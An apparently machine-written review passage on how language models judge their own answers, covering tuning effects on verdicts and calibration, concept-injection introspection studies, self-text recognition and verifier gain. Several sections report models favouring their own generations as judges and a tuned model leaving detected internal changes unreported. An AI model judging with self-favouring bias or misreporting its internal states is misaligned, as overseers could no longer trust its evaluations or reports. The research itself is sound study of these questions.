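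Surprise also detects planted errors more easily than a model's own. When a model makes a mistake, it draws the wrong token from its own distribution, so the token is often one to which it gave a high probability. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that OLMo-7B's perplexity (a measure of average surprise) on its own answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.504, where 0.5 is chance. Mistral-7B's perplexity on the same answers reached 0.812. A model's perplexity on its own answers isn't always this uninformative, since Qwen-7B's reached 0.793, higher than that of two other models on those answers. OLMo's entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, also reached 0.774 on its own answers. Still, a test with planted errors probably overstates how much surprise can contribute to self-evaluation.

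The abstract also reports that instruction tuning amplified the verdict signal more than fivefold at 7 billion parameters. A larger signal does not necessarily distinguish right solutions from wrong ones more reliably. If tuning multiplied the whole right-hand side of the formula by five, the gap between verdicts on right and wrong solutions would grow fivefold, but the AUROC would stay the same.

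Tuning seems to exaggerate differences in this way. Yeom and colleagues studied cases where a model began its answer with the wrong token despite giving the right answer at least 20% probability. In tuned Qwen models, the average probability of that wrong token rose with size, from 0.31 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.57 at 72 billion. In base models of the same sizes, it stayed near 0.30. Greater confidence could therefore explain a good part of the fivefold increase. It can't explain a difference that appears after tuning if the base model's verdicts don't differ at all, because there is no difference to enlarge.

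### What 1,000 examples changed

The study's last experiment is therefore its most informative. The researchers took Llama-3.1-8B base, which had failed the verdict test most clearly, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples in which the only training target was YES or NO. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Five minutes of training raised the gap between the model's verdicts on correct and corrupted solutions from zero to +2.67.

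The abstract doesn't give the unit. If the figure is a difference in log-odds, the odds of a "YES" are about fourteen times as high after a correct solution as after a corrupted one. A model without label bias would then give "YES" a probability of about 0.79 after a correct solution and 0.21 after a corrupted one.

A thousand labels are far too few to teach a model competition mathematics, so the fine-tuned model must have learned in pretraining most of what it uses to tell the solutions apart. The 160-prompt training by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, is weaker evidence for this because a judge model rated thousands of answers in that work.

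But the experiment doesn't fully show that the base model already had a judgement and only lacked a way to state it. A thousand labelled solutions are also enough to train a probe, and this fine-tune in effect trains one and connects it to two words. As with Laubrock's probes, a feature that predicts the label need not be a judgement. If the researchers corrupted the training and test solutions in the same way, the model may have learned what their corruptions look like. They would also need to repeat the perception tests after the fine-tune to support the abstract's claim that it left perception untouched.

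One control would be to train another model on the same examples with shuffled labels, so that it learns to reply YES or NO but not which reply fits which solution. If this model's gap stayed at zero, practice with the format could not explain the improvement. A second control would be to test the fine-tuned model on its own mistakes, to see whether the skill extends beyond planted errors.

### Why Qwen base models may differ

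Neither abstract explains why the Qwen base models could state a verdict and the others couldn't. Qwen's developers may have included instruction-like data late in pretraining, which would have trained the base models to answer questions about a text. Laubrock's results on a true-or-false task are consistent with this. The base models of Qwen3 and Olmo 3, whose developers document such data, answered as asked, while those of Gemma 3 mostly didn't. This evidence is circumstantial, covers only three model families, and involves a newer generation of Qwen than the AIME study.

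The 2022 results of Kadavath and colleagues count somewhat against the hypothesis. Their base models ranked their own answers reasonably well by P(True), even though developers probably mixed less instruction data into pretraining then. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters and the tasks were mostly easier than AIME, so model size and task difficulty may matter as much as the data.

Qwen's base models may instead have seen more mathematics, which would strengthen $q$ without changing $k$. They may also have seen these problems, which were all public before the release of Qwen2.5. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which never produced one in 1,024 attempts. Larger Qwen models might have memorised more.

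Olmo 3's developers published checkpoints from different stages of training, so researchers could test the instruction-data hypothesis by giving the model the verdict test before and after the phase that introduces instruction data. Until someone does this, a self-correction method that works on a Qwen base model shouldn't be assumed to work on base models in general.

### How much of the gain is output format

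Instruction tuning teaches a model, among other things, which replies are allowed. Kung and Peng (2023) measured this in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* by tuning a 770-million-parameter version of T5, an older language model, on 756 tasks and testing it on 119 others.

In one experiment, researchers removed the meaning from the task definitions, leaving only the list of permitted labels for classification tasks and nothing for other tasks. The models trained this way did almost as well as models trained with full definitions. In another experiment, they trained models on demonstrations that had the right format but wrong answers. With up to 50 training examples per task, these models did about as well as models trained on correct demonstrations, but with 200 they did slightly worse.

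Before tuning, only 27% of T5's replies on classification tasks were permitted labels. One training example per task raised this share to 97% and accuracy from 12.8% to 43%. Choosing permitted labels at random gave 42.6% accuracy, so learning the labels could explain almost all of this gain. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so further training taught the model something about the tasks.

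Kung and Peng also showed that a model's wrongly formatted answers can hide its ability. T0, another instruction-tuned model, gave a permitted label only 65% of the time and had an accuracy of 34.0%, worse than random guessing. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to the permitted labels, accuracy rose to 51.3%.

Comparing the logits of "Yes" and "No" also restricts the verdict to those two words. Formatting can therefore explain why a base model writes something irrelevant when asked for a verdict, but not why a comparison of the two logits would fail to favour correct solutions over corrupted ones. To favour correct solutions, the model has to learn to connect a solution's content with the two words. The Llama fine-tune suggests that learning this connection also takes little training.

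Kung and Peng tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters, none of them preference-tuned. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached 59.2% accuracy on classification tasks when trained with full definitions and 56.6% when trained with labels alone. Both scores are well above random guessing, so the model had learned more than the format, mostly without the help of the definitions.

### Earlier tests of text evaluation

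Researchers can also avoid the need for a verdict. Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, rated a text by how probable a model finds it under an instruction to write a good one. To rate the fluency of a summary, they put the source text after an instruction to generate a fluent and grammatical summary, and then calculated the probability of the summary's tokens:

$$\text{GPTScore}(h \mid d, a, S) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p\big(h_t \mid h_{<t},\, T(d, a, S)\big)$$

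The text $h$ has $m$ tokens, $d$ describes the task, $a$ defines the quality of interest, $S$ is the source text, and $T$ is the template that combines them into a prompt. Fu and colleagues gave all tokens the same weight $w_t$. The model never has to produce a "Yes" or a number, so the method suits a base model that can't state its judgement in words.

GPTScore used the probability a model assigns to a text as a measure of the text's quality, and compared these scores with human ratings across 19 models and 37 datasets. The models included untuned GPT-2 and OPT models and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 and T5. Adding an instruction that defined the desired quality made the scores more reliable, and adding examples helped further. However, the base and tuned models came from different families, so the study can't isolate the effect of tuning. Its closest comparison is between two tuned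 versions of GPT-3, and the one trained on human feedback did worse in most settings. The method is also weak for self-evaluation because a model tends to assign high probability to its own text, including the mistakes.

In *CriticBench*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) asked 17 models, including several base models and their tuned versions, to judge whether answers were correct. The answers, about 3,800 in total, came from eight models on 15 datasets covering mathematics, common sense, symbolic reasoning, code and algorithmic tasks. Every judge saw the same answers, so the models were mostly judging other models' answers rather than their own.

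Their measure is the F1 score for detecting wrong answers, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected answers that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects). They tested the base models only with examples in the prompt. In that setting, the scores out of 100 were:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 41.3 | 42.3 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 32.5 | 47.8 |
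| LLaMA-2 70B | 52.5 | 59.9 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 64.0 | 53.7 |

Tuning seems to help the LLaMA-2 models, especially the middle one, and to harm Mixtral. But the F1 score depends heavily on how often a judge rejects. Of the answers in the benchmark, 51.63% were wrong. A judge that rejected everything would have a precision of 0.516 and a recall of 1, and therefore an F1 score of

$$\frac{2 \times 0.516 \times 1}{0.516 + 1} \approx 0.68$$

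or 68 out of 100. No model in the table reaches this. Lin and colleagues compare their results with random guessing, which scores 50.8, and this makes several judges look more capable than the measure can establish. The base version of Mixtral may evaluate better than the tuned one, or it may just reject more.

Vicuna-13B, a tuned model, has the opposite bias, towards accepting answers. It rejected 22% of the answers when it judged without examples, and only 4.8% when it had to reason first. Its F1 scores were 41 and 12, far below random guessing but above the 31 and 9 or so that a judge would score by rejecting answers at random at the same rates. Vicuna's verdicts therefore contained some information about which answers were wrong, but its bias towards acceptance hid this. An AUROC computed from the logits would have shown it directly, for the base models too.

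Lin and colleagues also had the models correct the answers, and they write that models with RLHF consistently did this better than base models. In their figures, the RLHF models did better only when both were told which answers were wrong, and then by at most 1.5 percentage points. Without that information, all three LLaMA-2 base models ended up with more correct answers than their tuned versions, by 2 to 4 points.

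### When tuned models misstate the answer

Even after instruction tuning, a model can give the wrong answer when a probe can read the right one from its internal signal. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a large gap of this kind in eight instruction-tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 80 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect in which the evidence in the prompt contradicted common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe recovered the right answer at least 96.9% of the time in every model. The models' own replies were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time, with no improvement from the smallest model to the largest.

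There are reasons to doubt both figures. The right answer to every question is the opposite of the common-sense answer, so unless the researchers trained the probe on other kinds of questions, it could succeed by finding the common-sense answer and reversing it. The models' replies are also hard to interpret, because "Yes" was right for 47.5% of the questions. The paper rejects the idea that the models blindly gave the same reply each time, but DeepSeek-7B's accuracy was exactly 47.5%, the same as always answering "Yes". Always answering "No" would score 52.5%, which equals the highest accuracy any model reached. A bias toward one answer may therefore explain some of the gap, though it doesn't explain the model that scored 35%.

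Changing the required reply separates a judgement from its expression more cleanly. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) does this by, for example, telling the model to reply "No" if a proposed answer is correct and "Yes" if it isn't. In the formula, the new instruction should reverse the sign of $k$ and leave $q$ unchanged. Some verdicts fail to reverse, and so express the opposite of the model's usual assessment. Even in those cases, the paper recovered the usual assessment with a readout from a part of the activations that stays stable when the instruction changes. The readout was fitted to the model's ordinary verdicts, without any labels of correctness. It can therefore bypass an error in expression, but where the ordinary verdicts are poor, it was fitted to poor data.

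Stronger models still sometimes fail to select a right answer when they have produced one. *The Self-Verification Cliff* tested two models on 86 AIME problems, with eight attempts at each. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems but selected a right one on only 41.9%. The gap was larger for the stronger of the two models. Only the developers can inspect such models' activations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the signal was missing or the model failed to express it.

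### Whether tuning also improves the evaluation

Training can improve evaluation itself. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), researchers trained a model to write better answers in a domain such as mathematics and tracked how well it verified them. Its verification didn't improve correspondingly. Solving and verifying are therefore partly separate skills, and a model that gets better at one may need separate training in the other. According to the paper's title, however, learning to verify does improve reasoning. This is hard to explain if verification training only connects an existing signal to the word "Yes", because that wouldn't help a model solve problems.

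Ordinary instruction tuning, however, doesn't target verification as that training did, so the probe results from the previous section are more relevant to it. Those results are mixed. The truthfulness direction hardly changed with tuning, but Yeom and colleagues found that probes did better on tuned models at nearly all layers, with the largest advantage in the middle ones. A change confined to the output format would not appear so early in the network. But these probes predicted an answer's correctness before the model had written it, so tuning may have improved the model's preparation for answering more than its evaluation of finished text.

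An experiment could test whether tuning improves a model's evaluation of answers or only its expression of that evaluation. Researchers would give a base model and its tuned version the same finished solutions, including errors that the base model made itself, then train a probe on each model and record each model's Yes and No logits. If tuning raised the AUROC of the verdicts but not of the probes, it would have improved expression. If both rose, it would probably have improved evaluation as well. Researchers could also check whether the gains transfer to other subjects. A model that has learned on mathematics problems to connect its judgement to "Yes" and "No" should also give better verdicts on code or trivia, because the question and the two words are the same, whereas skill at spotting algebra mistakes should mostly help with algebra.

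The existing evidence suggests that the larger effect of ordinary instruction tuning is to help a model express its internal signal as a verdict, mainly because 1,000 training examples were enough to give Llama-3.1-8B base a usable verdict. However, this evidence comes from one model and from planted errors, and the examples were all about verification. A general instruction dataset may teach the connection between signal and verdict less directly, or it may teach a model to sound sure of its verdicts before they are accurate.

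## What preference tuning and reinforcement learning do to confidence and self-report

Preference tuning and reinforcement learning, unlike instruction tuning, train a model to write responses that earn a high score, which changes what the model's probabilities mean. Preference tuning tends to make a model more confident than its accuracy justifies, but it also seems to make the model more reliable when giving one kind of report about its own activations.

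### Why training on rewards produces overconfidence

Suppose a model faces many similar questions, each with two plausible answers. Answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for 30%, and the model can't tell which questions are which. If the training text gives the right answers and the model assigns A a probability of $p$, its average loss in next-token training is

$$L(p) = -0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

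Suppose A is the right answer 70% of the time and B the other 30%, and a model gives A probability $p$. Its average log loss is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where it is 0.61. Raising $p$ to 0.99 increases the average to 1.39, because the loss is large whenever B is right. Next-token training therefore pushes $p$ towards the actual frequency of A.

Now suppose that the model instead earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average reward is

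$$R(p) = 0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

which keeps rising until $p = 1$. The reward-maximising model gives A every time and is right 70% of the time, while a model that matched the frequencies would be right only 58% of the time. The training has made the model more accurate, but its confidence in A is now 100% instead of 70%.

RLHF and DPO usually include a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point, which softens this effect. The best policy then multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, where $r$ is the answer's average reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the model starts at 0.7, a $\beta$ of 0.1 takes it to 0.99 and a $\beta$ of 1 takes it to 0.78, which is still somewhat overconfident.

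With a penalty, the model's confidence can still rank questions correctly. For $\beta = 0.1$, a question that started at 60% ends at 92%, and one that started at 90% ends above 99.9%. This fits Kadavath and colleagues' finding that a single temperature could largely correct the probabilities of their RLHF models. Without a penalty, every question ends at 100%, so confidence no longer ranks them.

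Overconfidence also reduces the variety of answers a verifier can choose from. If the frequency-matching model answers each question eight times, at least one answer is right for about 98% of the questions. For the reward-maximising model, the figure is still only 70%, because it never answers B. A perfect verifier would therefore help the first model a lot but wouldn't help the second.

The miscalibration comes from the choice of reward, and reinforcement learning with a different reward could train a model to state its confidence accurately. For example, a developer could ask the model to state a confidence $c$ and reward it with $-(c-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is highest at $c = 0.7$.

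### Calibration before and after tuning

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) made this problem widely known with a plot of the model's calibration before and after post-training. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probability for an answer closely matched how often it was right, but the match was clearly worse after post-training. The same year, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues reported in *Just Ask for Calibration* that when models tuned with human feedback were asked to state their confidence, the stated figures tended to be better calibrated than the models' token probabilities. Damage to the probabilities therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to stated verdicts.

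When the answer is a single letter, its token probability is a natural measure of the model's confidence. When the question is open, the model's confidence in an answer is spread over different phrasings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore measured calibration over meanings. They gave the model five worked examples, sampled 50 replies to each question at temperature 1, and grouped the replies by meaning. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies mean Paris, the model's answer is Paris with a confidence of 0.7.

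They ran more than 650 of these evaluations on base and tuned models, from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. When the base models answered directly, in a word or a sentence, nearly all of them were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. More accurate models weren't better calibrated. The tuned models were often miscalibrated and typically overconfident.

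Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models are calibrated because pretraining already makes the easy changes that would correct miscalibration. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when it puts 70% of its probability on one meaning. It could lower its loss by reducing the probability of every phrasing of that answer in those cases. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds such adjustments when they are easy to learn.

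To make the adjustment, a model must know from the question alone which answer it is likely to give. The researchers tested this by training small LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers. The models that could easily predict their answers were also better calibrated. Predicting an answer before writing it is a kind of self-knowledge, but it differs from judging an answer already written.

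Under the theory, calibration can survive instruction tuning because it uses the same loss as pretraining, but there is no such assurance for DPO or reinforcement learning. A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B is consistent with this. The base model and the version with only instruction tuning were both better calibrated than the version that also had DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This comparison is the most useful part of the study for separating the effects of each stage, but it covers only one small model and one preference-tuning recipe.

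When base models reason step by step on mathematics, they lose their calibration and become underconfident. For example, a model might reach the right answer in 60% of its attempts and scattered wrong answers in the rest. The most common answer is then nearly always right, but its measured confidence is only 0.6. The theory predicts a calibration problem here, because the model usually can't know its final answer before it has reasoned. When the tuned models reasoned, they were also underconfident on grade-school problems, but they were overconfident on harder ones.

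Base models' confidence is not always trustworthy either, because their calibration also fails on problems that need reasoning, which many self-correction methods target. Underconfidence does little harm to a majority vote, but it would cause a method that revises every answer below a fixed confidence level to revise many correct ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues did not study stated confidence. In a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues argue that it improves in reasoning models. The loss of calibration over sampled answers therefore may not extend to the confidence a reasoning model states when asked.

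### Detecting a concept injected into the activations

A model's answer to "How sure are you?" is useful only if it depends on something inside the model. One way to test whether a model can report on its activations is to change them and ask the model whether it detects a change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) did this using concept injection.

To inject the concept "bread", the researcher records the model's activations $h_{\text{bread}}$ at the end of a prompt such as "Tell me about bread". Subtracting the average activations $\bar h$ for unrelated words leaves a vector for the concept. The researcher then adds this vector to the activations at one layer while the model processes a different prompt:

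$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(h_{\text{bread}} - \bar h)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The prompt tells the model that a researcher will inject a "thought" on half of the trials, and asks whether it detects one. A "yes" after an injection is a hit, and a "yes" without one is a false alarm. A hit rate of 40% shows nothing if the false-alarm rate is also 40%.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models in Lindsey's tests, detected and named the injected concept on about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. The released models gave almost no false alarms, while the base models gave many and had no net success. Lindsey also tested unreleased variants that Anthropic had post-trained to avoid refusals. Some of these gave many false alarms, but for some older models they did better than the released versions, which tended not to take part. Post-training can therefore make such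 reports more accurate, but it can also suppress them.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the stage responsible by testing the published checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B. They also compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma3-27B:

| Checkpoint | False alarms | Hits minus false alarms (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, after instruction tuning | high | −11.5 |
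| OLMo, after DPO | about 0% | +9.8 |
| Gemma, base | 42.3% | −2.7 |
| Gemma, tuned | 0.0% | +38.2 |

OLMo's base checkpoint also gave many false alarms and couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. DPO was the first stage that nearly eliminated the false alarms, so the DPO checkpoint's hit rate must have been about 10%. Gemma's hit rate was about 40% before tuning and 38.2% after it, so nearly all of its improvement came from no longer saying "yes" when nothing had happened.

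The instruction-tuned OLMo's score of −11.5 doesn't necessarily mean that it detected injections and reported the opposite. A separate language model judged the replies and counted incoherent ones as "no". Any injections that garbled OLMo's replies would therefore have lowered the hit rate without affecting the false-alarm rate.

A difference in prompt format doesn't explain the Gemma result. The base model received the conversation as plain text with "User" and "Assistant" labels, and the tuned model received it in its chat template. When Macar and colleagues also gave the tuned model plain text, it detected fewer injections but still gave no false alarms.

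### Which part of preference tuning matters

Macar and colleagues then trained OLMo's instruction-tuned checkpoint themselves, using 5,000 preference pairs and varying the training method. *mechanisms of introspective awareness*, the summary that they posted on the forum LessWrong, gives these results:

| Further training of the instruction-tuned checkpoint | Hits minus false alarms (percentage points) |
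|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 |
| A different loss that contrasts the two responses | +14.3 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Instruction tuning on the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the start | −15.6 |

The model improved only when it was trained on correctly labelled pairs of better and worse responses, not on good responses alone. The topic of the pairs mattered less, since the score stayed positive when any one subject area was removed or when only one, such as code or mathematics, was used. Applying DPO directly to OLMo's base model also gave a positive score (+8.4), so instruction tuning isn't strictly necessary.

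The results depend on the penalty strength, $\beta$, though. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered OLMo's score to −0.3. After DPO, the Gemma base model scored −4.9 with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and only +4.6 at the best setting, far below the +38.2 of Google's tuned version. Ordinary DPO can therefore produce some of this ability, but most of tuned Gemma's ability must come from other data or other parts of its training.

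To explain the detections, Macar and colleagues traced features (patterns of activation that tend to have a recognisable meaning) through tuned Gemma's later layers and identified two groups. The features they call gates, in layers 45 to 61, are most active when there is no injection and promote the reply "No". The features they call evidence carriers are mostly just after the injected layer, and each responds to disturbances in its own range of directions. An injection activates the carriers, which suppress the gates, and the model can then reply "Yes".

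Interventions support this account. Resetting 200 gates to their no-injection values cut the hit rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injection trials into trials without an injection made the model report a "thought" up to 25.1% of the time. The most important gate responded much less clearly to injections in the base model. But the evidence for the circuit comes from Gemma, while most of the evidence for DPO comes from OLMo. Macar and colleagues also did not find out how training creates the gates.

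The circuit can also detect much more than it normally does. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma's activations raised the hit rate at a weaker injection strength from 10.8% to 63.8%, and raised false alarms to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector to the activations raised detection of new concepts by 74.7 percentage points, with no false alarms. The tuned model seems to leave changes it can detect unreported partly because it has learned to deny having internal states.

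### A simpler explanation for the reports

The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* argues that injecting a thought into a model mostly makes it less sure of any yes-or-no answer. Its author repeated the experiment on 14 open-weight models and added factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?". On average, injections moved the answers to these questions towards "Yes" as much as they moved the answer to the question about injected thoughts. When the correct answer was "Yes", as with "Is the Earth round?", injections pushed several models towards "No". The models differed greatly, and some did respond more strongly to the question about injected thoughts.

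This explanation could account for the pattern across checkpoints without any improvement in introspection. On this view, DPO would mainly have taught the model to answer "No" confidently. If a tuned model's logit for "Yes" is 6 below its logit for "No" before any injection, it answers "yes" 0.2% of the time, and an injection that shrinks the gap to 0.5 raises this to 38%. A base model whose gap is only 0.3 already answers "yes" 43% of the time, and shrinking its gap further can't raise that above 50%. These made-up gaps give rates close to those that Macar and colleagues measured in Gemma.

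The base model's 42.3% false-alarm rate also looks less like a failure in this light. According to the prompt, half of the trials contain an injection, and a model trained to match frequencies might well continue the conversation with "yes" about half of the time. One could test this by telling the base model that injections are rarer and checking whether its false-alarm rate falls accordingly. Macar and colleagues used such a prompt, with a stated rate of 20%, but on tuned models.

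But some injections must also push the model towards "yes". Tuned Gemma reported an injection at least 90% of the time for 55 of the 500 concepts, and a shrinking gap alone can never make "yes" more likely than "no".

The forum post also reports a test in which models were asked about one concept while another was injected. Across the 14 models, injecting "masquerades" shifted replies to a question about "oceans" towards "Yes" about as much as injecting "oceans" did. This is evidence against the idea that the yes-or-no reply reflects which concept is present. It is less of a problem for Macar and colleagues' account, which treats detecting a disturbance and naming the concept as mostly separate abilities. If the gates they describe favour "No" on questions in general, the two explanations may describe much the same thing.

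These reports also depend heavily on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that adding a document encouraging introspection cut the detection accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because false alarms rose to 97%. Gemma gave no false alarms, but only in trials numbered 1 to 10. When the prompt called the trial "Trial 30", Gemma reliably reported a thought about apples.

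### From injected concepts to wrong answers

None of this shows that preference tuning helps a model judge the quality of its answers. The circuit in Gemma appears to respond to an injection because this outside interference makes the activations unusual. But a wrong answer usually comes from ordinary activations. For example, a model can repeat a common misconception it has absorbed without anything unusual happening inside it.

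In another experiment, closer to self-evaluation, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey had also injected the concept "bread" into the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional, so its answer depended partly on its earlier activations and not just on the text. This is evidence that a model can check whether an output fits what it was about to say, but that check would miss any mistake the model was about to make.

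Researchers could test the connection by asking OLMo's checkpoints from before and after DPO to judge finished solutions. If the AUROC rose sharply after DPO, as detection of injected concepts did, the two abilities might share a mechanism.

### What changes at each stage

| Ability | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration over sampled answers | Largely survives in Mistral-7B | Falls in Mistral-7B | May fall in theory, but tests of released models mix the stages |
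| Detecting an injected concept | No useful detection in OLMo | Rises in OLMo, and slightly in Gemma | Comes after the ability has appeared in OLMo |
| Giving a verdict on a finished solution | Rises with a little targeted training in Llama-3.1-8B | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |

The last row matters most for self-correction but has the least evidence. The studies of calibration and injected concepts did not measure how well each checkpoint ranks its own finished answers. A loss of calibration after DPO doesn't by itself show that this ranking has worsened.

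## Judging one's own answers compared with another model's

When a model checks its own answer, it has to find mistakes that it made itself. If it has learned a wrong rule for dividing fractions, it applies that rule both when it solves a problem and when it checks the solution, so it accepts the wrong result. Another model that had learned the right rule would notice the error. A model might also accept its own wrong answer because it favours its own writing style, even when it knows enough to find the mistake. Using a different model as the judge could help with both problems, while rewriting the answer in another style would help only with the bias.

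### Recognising one's own text

A model could favour its own style without being able to identify the texts it wrote. If it can identify them, though, information about authorship could also influence its judgement. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested this ability in the chat and base versions of Llama3-8b. They gave the model a text, together with the writer's instructions and source material, and asked whether it had written the text. They then counted how often "Yes" got a higher probability after the model's own text than after a human's, a measure on which guessing would score 50%.

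| Texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Summaries and answers based on Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of documents | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model did better than chance on every set except Wikipedia, and the base model was at chance on all four. A constant bias towards "Yes" can't explain the base model's failure, because such a bias doesn't affect this score, just as it doesn't affect an AUROC. The base model's own texts can't fully explain the failure either, because it could hardly tell the chat model's texts from human ones.

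However, the chat model doesn't quite recognise its own writing. In an easier test, it saw two texts side by side and had to choose the one it had written. It could often do this even when another AI model had written the alternative, but its texts tended to be longer and it was using length as a clue. After the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, it could barely tell its own texts from those of other tuned models, though it could still tell its own from human texts. So it mostly recognises the style of a tuned assistant, and a bias towards that style would favour other tuned models too.

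Ackerman and Panickssery also found a direction in the chat model's activations that controls whether it claims to have written a text. They took 290 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly and subtracted its average activations for the human texts from those for its own texts. Adding this vector around layer 16 while the model replied could make it claim every text in the test, and subtracting the vector could make it deny writing any of them. When they removed the direction, the model claimed fewer than 30% of texts instead of about 50%. They could also change the verdict by adding the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged.

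The base model's activations were also further along this direction for texts it had written, but this was unrelated to its verdicts, and removing the direction didn't change its replies. Similarly, with corrupted solutions, some base models represented an error internally without reflecting it in their "Yes" or "No". In the chat model, activation along the direction is only weakly related to the verdicts. For its own document continuations, the correlation between a text's activation and the probability that the model claimed to have written it was about 0.11. The texts with the highest activation were cheerful and conversational, and those with the lowest were unpleasant or technical, so the direction may mostly represent how much a text sounds like an assistant.

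A probe can extract much more information about authorship from a model's activations than the model's answers provide. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarise BBC articles in one or two sentences. For each summary, they averaged a middle layer's activations over all tokens, then trained a linear classifier on these averages to separate the model's summaries from human ones. With only the summary as input, the classifier reached an AUROC of at least 0.985 for every model. Perplexity did nearly as well with the full prompt, but its AUROC fell to between 0.32 and 0.52 without the prompt.

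The probe's AUROC was 0.992 for Llama-3.1-8B, whereas the slightly older Llama3-8b chat model identified its own BBC summaries only 61% of the time when asked. The two experiments prepared their texts differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. However, the probe had thousands of labelled examples and only had to distinguish a model's text from human text, so it may detect AI writing in general. Ardoin and colleagues also added a different random vector to the activations of two copies of the same model as they wrote. For the 8-billion-parameter models, a small neural network could then tell almost without error which copy had written a text. Activations can therefore carry finer information about authorship than "AI or human", but in this experiment the researchers had added that information themselves.

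Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models that are better at recognising their own summaries favour them more strongly. This preference is a bias only if the summaries don't deserve it, which is hard to establish because people disagree about the quality of summaries. Problems with an answer key are better for testing this, because a judge that accepts a wrong answer is mistaken whoever wrote it.

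### How much a verifier adds

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied such problems using rejection sampling, in which a solver keeps producing answers until a verifier accepts one. They judge the verifier by its verifier gain. If the solver is right with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts a share $T$ of right answers and a share $F$ of wrong ones, then

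$$\text{gain} = \frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F} - p$$

The fraction is the precision of the accepted answers. Its numerator is the share of all answers that are right and accepted, and its denominator is the share that the verifier accepts in total. Some made-up cases show how this differs from the verifier's accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are correct:

| Case | Solver accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verifier accuracy | Precision | Gain |
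|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak solver, lenient verifier | 60% | 90% | 60% | 70% | 69.2% | 9.2 points |
| Strong solver, very lenient verifier | 90% | 99% | 80% | 91.1% | 91.8% | 1.8 points |
| Weak solver, stricter verifier | 60% | 90% | 20% | 86% | 87.1% | 27.1 points |

The strong solver's verifier has the highest accuracy in the table but contributes the least. Most of its accuracy comes from the solver, since accepting every answer would already make it 90% accurate. It also has less room to help, because even a perfect verifier could raise the solver's 90% accuracy by at most 10 points.

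The two cases with the weak solver show how much shared mistakes can weaken verification. Suppose half of the solver's wrong answers come from false beliefs and half from careless slips, and that checking catches 80% of slips. If the solver verifies its own answers, it misses every error caused by a false belief, so it accepts $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 60\%$ of its wrong answers. A verifier that doesn't share those beliefs and catches 80% of both kinds of error accepts only 20%, and its gain is almost three times as large.

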